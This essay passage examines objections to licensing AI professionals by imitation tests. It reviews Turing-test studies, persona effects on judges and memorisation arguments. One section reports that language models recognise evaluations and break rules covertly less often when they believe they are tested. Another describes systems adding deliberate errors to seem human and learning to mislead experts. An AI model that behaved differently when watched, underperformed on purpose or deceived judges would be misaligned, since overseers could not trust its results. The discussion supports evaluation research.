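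The organisers should base the sample size on companies, not months, because one wrong rule can cause errors in all twelve of a company's monthly closes. By the rule of three, a test on 30 companies with no material misstatement would still leave a true failure rate of up to 10 per cent plausible. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 300 such companies. Having two bookkeepers each redo a year's accounts for all 300 would mean 7,200 monthly closes, which few organisers could afford.

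A cheaper plan would start with 30 companies' past records, then move to live accounts under supervision. An accountant would approve each close at first, and later compare the main balances with outside records every quarter. A quarterly check against the lender's statement would have caught the loan error in March, when it was $9,000.

A system that passed could reasonably close the books of similar companies between those checks. Testing an AI auditor would require different cases, in which someone had tried to hide misstatements and managers gave plausible but false explanations. The human auditor who signed the opinion would still need to see enough evidence to defend it as her own.

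## Objections to imitation as a standard of competence

A regulator who licensed an AI bookkeeper, doctor or lawyer because experts couldn't tell its work from a professional's would be relying on an argument with several steps:

1. Experts questioned the system and a professional, and could not tell which was which.
2. If experts can't tell the two apart, the system's answers are as good as the professional's.
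3. If its answers in the test are that good, it can handle other cases of the same kind equally well.
4. If it can handle them, it will do so when it works for real clients.
5. Whoever does the work as well as a professional may do it without supervision.

Therefore, the system may work without supervision.

Critics have attacked every step of the argument for the Turing test, but most were arguing about whether machines think. Some of their objections matter more, and some less, when the question is whether to grant a licence.

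### Finding no difference

A system passes an imitation test when the judges find no difference between it and a human professional. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, point out that psychology students learn early on never to design an experiment to detect nothing. If the judges find no difference, there may be none, or they may have asked the wrong questions. To rule out the second possibility, the organisers would have to know which questions would reveal a difference, and they could then ask those questions directly and mark the answers.

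Hayes and Ford also complain that the game gives no partial credit. A player that is unconvincing a tenth of the time will almost always lose, so a nearly perfect system gets the same result as a hopeless one.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, partly addressed the first complaint by including the chatbot ELIZA, which attentive judges ought to catch. Their judges, students and paid online participants, chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. They chose the person over ELIZA 77 per cent of the time, so they weren't just guessing. But this only shows that they could notice a difference as large as the one between ELIZA and a person. A tenancy lawyer might spot a crude chatbot at once and still miss a system that gets one deadline in fifty wrong.

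### Judges who respond to manner

A system's answers may be worse than a professional's even if experts can't tell them apart, because the experts may be paying attention to the wrong things. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that judges may reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style, or accept a mindless one because people are easily fooled. The secretary of the man who created the chatbot ELIZA asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

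Jones and Bergen measured how much manner matters. They told some of the language models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The others learnt only that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human, along with some background information. The table gives the share of games in which judges took the program for the human:

| Program | With the persona | Without it |
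|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% |

Each game set the program against a real person, so a score of 50 per cent would mean that judges did no better than chance. With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human more often than the real person was. The persona doubled its score without adding any knowledge of law or medicine. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly better than ELIZA, a program that picks replies by matching keywords, which suggests that the test is a poor measure of knowledge.

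The judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They mentioned style most often when explaining their verdicts. Some took ELIZA for a person because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Others took the player who didn't know something for the human, and were right more often than most. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making human-like mistakes, not by showing what they knew.

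More time didn't help the judges. In a repeat with 15-minute games, they mistook GPT-5, using the same persona, for the human 59 per cent of the time. None of these models is current, but the result mainly concerns human judges, so it should hold for newer models too.

Jones and Bergen reply that stylistic tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the program has to seem more human than the real person beside it. They are probably right that a model needs considerable ability to win. But GPT-4.5 had the same ability with and without the persona, and it passed only when given the persona. A vendor could therefore turn a failure into a pass by changing the system's tone.

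The vendor may not have to work out which tone to use. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers gave a model the description of the experiment that human players received and asked it to write its own instructions for the role. They added only a limit on length, and the model passed a Turing test in Finland. The study had 36 games, which is too few to establish how well the method works.

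A defender of professional tests could fairly say that these judges were laypeople trying to spot a human, whereas a tenancy lawyer would ask about tenancy law. That favours using expert judges, but their ratings also shift with an answer's length and with who they think wrote it, as the failures of blinding in medical studies showed.

### A more demanding judge

*In defense of the Turing test* (Neufeld and Finnestad, 2020) argues that the test works if the judge questions the players hard enough. It answers critics who thought free conversation lets a chatbot bluff. The chatbot Eugene Goostman, for example, claimed to be 13 years old and dodged awkward questions. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it suggested three and changed the subject to Aaronson's job.

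One of those critics, Hector Levesque, wanted to replace the conversation with short questions that need common sense. One example says that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and asks what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer is the suitcase. Neufeld and Finnestad object that such questions only test what the machine already understands. In a conversation, each side also has to work out what the other means, and a persistent judge can see whether the machine is doing so.

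They call the result a "practical working understanding", in which each side is sure enough of the other's meaning to take the next step. "Sure enough" means above some threshold of probability, such as 95 per cent. The threshold depends on the stakes, so they would set a different one for a medical diagnosis than for going out to brunch.

The threshold matters because small doubts add up. Suppose a lawyer relies on 14 details of a tenant's story and is 95 per cent sure that she has understood each one. If the doubts are independent, the chance that she has understood all 14 is only

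*0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49 per cent.*

A tenant who says she has "been given notice" might mean an eviction notice or a notice of a rent increase, and a competent adviser asks which. If the adviser asks enough questions to be 99.5 per cent sure of each detail, the chance that every detail is right rises to about 93 per cent.

Most of the professional tests did not measure the skill this defence picks out, because they supplied complete facts. Jones and Bergen's results also do little to weaken the defence, since judges who mostly make small talk are not the critical questioners Neufeld and Finnestad have in mind. Judges who can't ask anything are even further from that ideal. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who read transcripts of earlier games found GPT-4 more human than real people. The judges in many professional tests also only read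 finished answers.

A judge can ask probing questions without having to guess which player is the machine. Neufeld and Finnestad themselves imagine a version of the test in which the machine doesn't hide what it is, like Google's system for booking hair appointments by phone. An examiner could question a system that is openly an AI, as in a viva, and mark both the facts it draws out and the advice it gives. This would preserve what is valuable in their defence of the Turing test without requiring imitation.

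In another paper, Neufeld and Finnestad argue that the game's difficulty may be a reason to leave it unchanged. That argument no longer holds for short games with lay judges, because language models now pass them.

### Rewarding human weaknesses

Hayes and Ford also think that resembling a person is the wrong goal, and they compare it with early attempts at flight. Inventors gave their machines beaks and flapping wings because birds were the only flyers they could copy. Progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and worked separately on problems such as lift, power and control. Aeroplanes are useful even though none could pass for a bird. Hayes and Ford argue that software is likewise often useful because it is unlike us, and they look forward to owning an "idiot savant" that prepares their taxes.

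An imitation test pushes developers to copy human flaws instead of improving a system's competence. One program that won the Loebner Prize was designed to sometimes mistype a word and correct it at human speed. Hayes and Ford conclude that the test calls for an "artificial con artist" instead of an artificial intelligence.

An imitation test can do harm by rewarding a system for hiding its superior accuracy, whereas faking a typing error is harmless. Suppose accountants make mistakes in four out of 100 tax returns and an AI system makes them in only one. Judges who saw enough returns could identify the system by its lower error rate. To blend in, it would have to put mistakes in three more returns per 100, so a firm with 10,000 clients would send out 300 extra wrong returns a year. Eliot's Level 6 is the extreme case of this "artificial stupidity", but the incentive begins as soon as a system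 is noticeably better than the people it replaces.

People can also fail a test of seeming human. *Who are you?* (2026) reports an earlier game in which each judge talked to a single player. Judges thought the real people were human only 66 per cent of the time. Nobody would take away a doctor's licence for failing such a test, so it is hard to see why a similar result should decide whether a machine gets one.

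Turing replied that passing the test is good evidence even if failing it isn't. Neufeld and Finnestad add that Turing let the machine use tricks to hide that it was a machine, but never suggested tricks to hide a lack of intelligence. Gonçalves also thinks it is unfair to Turing to say that the test encourages fooling people.

These replies work as a defence of Turing's paper, but they are less useful to a regulator, who acts on failures as well as passes. If the regulator rejected the tax system in the example because it was recognisable as a machine, the accountants' clients would keep getting four times as many wrong returns as the system would produce. The regulator could ignore failures, but would then need another test for the systems that failed, and might as well use that test from the start.

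### Memorised answers

Even if the system's answers in the test were as good as the professional's, its performance on other cases would depend on how it produced those answers. In his best-known argument, Block imagines a machine that produces its answers without any thought.

Ned Block imagines a machine whose programmers decide how long the test will last, say an hour. They list every message a judge could type first and write one sensible reply to each. They then do the same for every message that could follow each reply, and so on until the hour is up. During the test, the machine finds the judge's message in the list and prints the stored reply. It would talk as sensibly as a person for the whole hour, but the programmers would have done all the thinking. Block concludes that whether even perfect behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

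No one could build this machine, because the number of possible conversations grows too fast. If a judge has ten sensible choices for each word, a 20-word question can take 10²⁰ forms, and a series of four such questions can take 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shieber worked out the limit more carefully in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). He reports in a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a memorising machine could pass a test of at most a few seconds, and that he assumed only the laws of physics. Block can answer that he was explaining what intelligence means, so it doesn't matter whether the machine could be built.

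*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes the continuing dispute over today's language models. Some people infer that the models think because they have passed the Turing test, some accept that they passed but deny that they think, and others deny that they have passed. A tenant with an eviction notice doesn't need to know who is right, because if Block's machine had correct advice stored for every question about her tenancy, she could safely follow it.

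A system that had memorised only the answers to the 500 questions in a test bank could score 100 per cent and then fail its next client. Even a system with a complete list of answers would start giving wrong advice on the day the law changed, unless somebody updated the list.

A regulator should care about how a system reaches its answers because that affects how it will handle untested cases. Testers can learn a good deal about this process from the outside by keeping the questions secret and changing one fact at a time. For example, the advice may need to change if a tenant paid her arrears a day after the deadline instead of a day before, but it should stay the same if only her surname is different. A system that relied on a stored list of answers would soon fail such a test. Shieber similarly argues that the Turing test can itself reveal the extra conditions that its critics consider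 necessary for intelligence.

Testing a system from the outside still misses errors too rare to turn up in the number of cases testers can afford to run. Engineers who can inspect the system may find some of these errors, for example by discovering that its advice depends partly on the client's postcode.

### Behaviour outside the test

A system that can do good work may still behave differently when nobody is testing it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

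Language models can often recognise tests too. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. The best models distinguished them much better than chance, though not as well as people did. In the same year OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they believed they were being evaluated. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, by a large group of independent experts, concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and that this made testing before release less reliable.

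These findings mean that a regulator can't assume a system will behave in a clinic as it did in a test, particularly if the test looks artificial. They do not show that any model gives real clients worse tax advice than it gives examiners.

Imitation tests make the problem worse, because the system usually has to be told that it is playing a game, as Jones and Bergen told their models. No clinic would tell its system to convince patients that it is human, so the system it used would have different instructions from the one that passed. Jones and Bergen's results with and without the persona show how much a change of instructions can matter. Whatever test a regulator chooses, the system should take it with exactly the instructions it will have at work.

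Testers can remove many of the other clues by using real cases in their usual format, including spelling mistakes and missing documents. Trial runs on live cases and random checks after approval also help. Human candidates behave better in front of examiners too, but employers, colleagues and clients continue to observe them afterwards. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, proposes judging machine intelligence itself in a similar way, by a community's verdict instead of by success at deception.

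### Wisdom, values and responsibility

Finally, a system that is as reliable with real clients as a professional might still be unfit to work alone if the job involves more than giving reliable answers. Powell (2019), in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, argues that medicine involves more. He accepts that AI could imitate a doctor who answers a simple factual question. But many medical decisions require value judgements, and a patient may reasonably choose a course that logic alone would not recommend. Doctors have to weigh risks under uncertainty and decide with the patient. Powell thinks this often requires wisdom more than intelligence, and concludes that AI should complement doctors rather than replace them.

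Powell doubted that AI would ever pass for a doctor in a complex consultation, and he stressed the doctor's empathy. Part of this argument is now out of date, because patient actors have since rated AMIE's manner above that of physicians in text consultations. However, a system can sound kind without weighing a patient's values well.

Two patients can have the same irregular heartbeat and identical medical figures, yet the right decision about treatment may be different for each. A drug would lower their risk of a stroke but raise their risk of serious bleeding. One patient watched her mother live for years with the effects of a stroke and wants to avoid that above all. The other works with sharp tools, far from a hospital, and is more afraid of bleeding.

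Testers can give two actors the same medical history but different priorities, then check whether the system asks what matters to each of them, explains the risks and adjusts its advice. If it fails, a regulator could still let it collect the history and set out the options, and leave the decision to the patient and a doctor. Powell's argument therefore supports limiting which tasks are delegated, but it doesn't show that wisdom is impossible to test.

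Powell also warns that a good tool may fail once people have to work with it. He and his colleagues had studied software that assessed how urgently patients needed care. Doctors didn't trust it to take clinical risks and worried about who would be accountable. Its settings therefore ended up so cautious that it would have added to their urgent work instead of reducing it. AI in medicine has to pass what Powell calls the "implementation game", which a trial in a working clinic can measure but a comparison of written answers can't.

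A test of skill can't determine who is responsible for a system's work. However high the system scores, the regulator still has to decide that, as the Solicitors Regulation Authority did with Garfield.Law.

### Which objections reach other tests

Preference and agreement tests avoid some of these objections but not all:

| Objection | Imitation test | Preference test | Agreement test |
|---|---|---|---|
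| It rewards hiding what the system is | Yes | No | No |
| Better work can lower the score | Yes | Only if judges don't recognise it as better | Yes, if professionals' decisions are the answer key |
| Style can sway the judges | Yes | Yes | Hardly, if only decisions count |
| The system may have memorised the answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It may behave differently in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The job involves values and responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

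It is hard to prove that there is no difference between a system and a professional, and this is a problem for any test that a system passes by equalling a professional. The problem depends more on the pass mark than on the kind of test. A preference test can avoid it by requiring judges to prefer the system's work to the professional's.

In a preference test, a tax system with fewer errors has nothing to hide, provided that the judges check the returns.

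An agreement test hardly depends on style, but good work can lower a system's score. If an AI system refuses to renew a prescription because of a drug interaction that the pharmacist overlooked, its decision counts as a mistake. A separate panel could review the cases where the two disagreed, along with a sample of those where they agreed, without knowing which decision was the system's.

Only the imitation test rewards deception for its own sake. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego, and the models he tested lied well. Clients need to be able to trust what a doctor or lawyer tells them, but a developer who trained a system to win the game would be teaching it to mislead experts, including the kind of people who would later have to supervise it.
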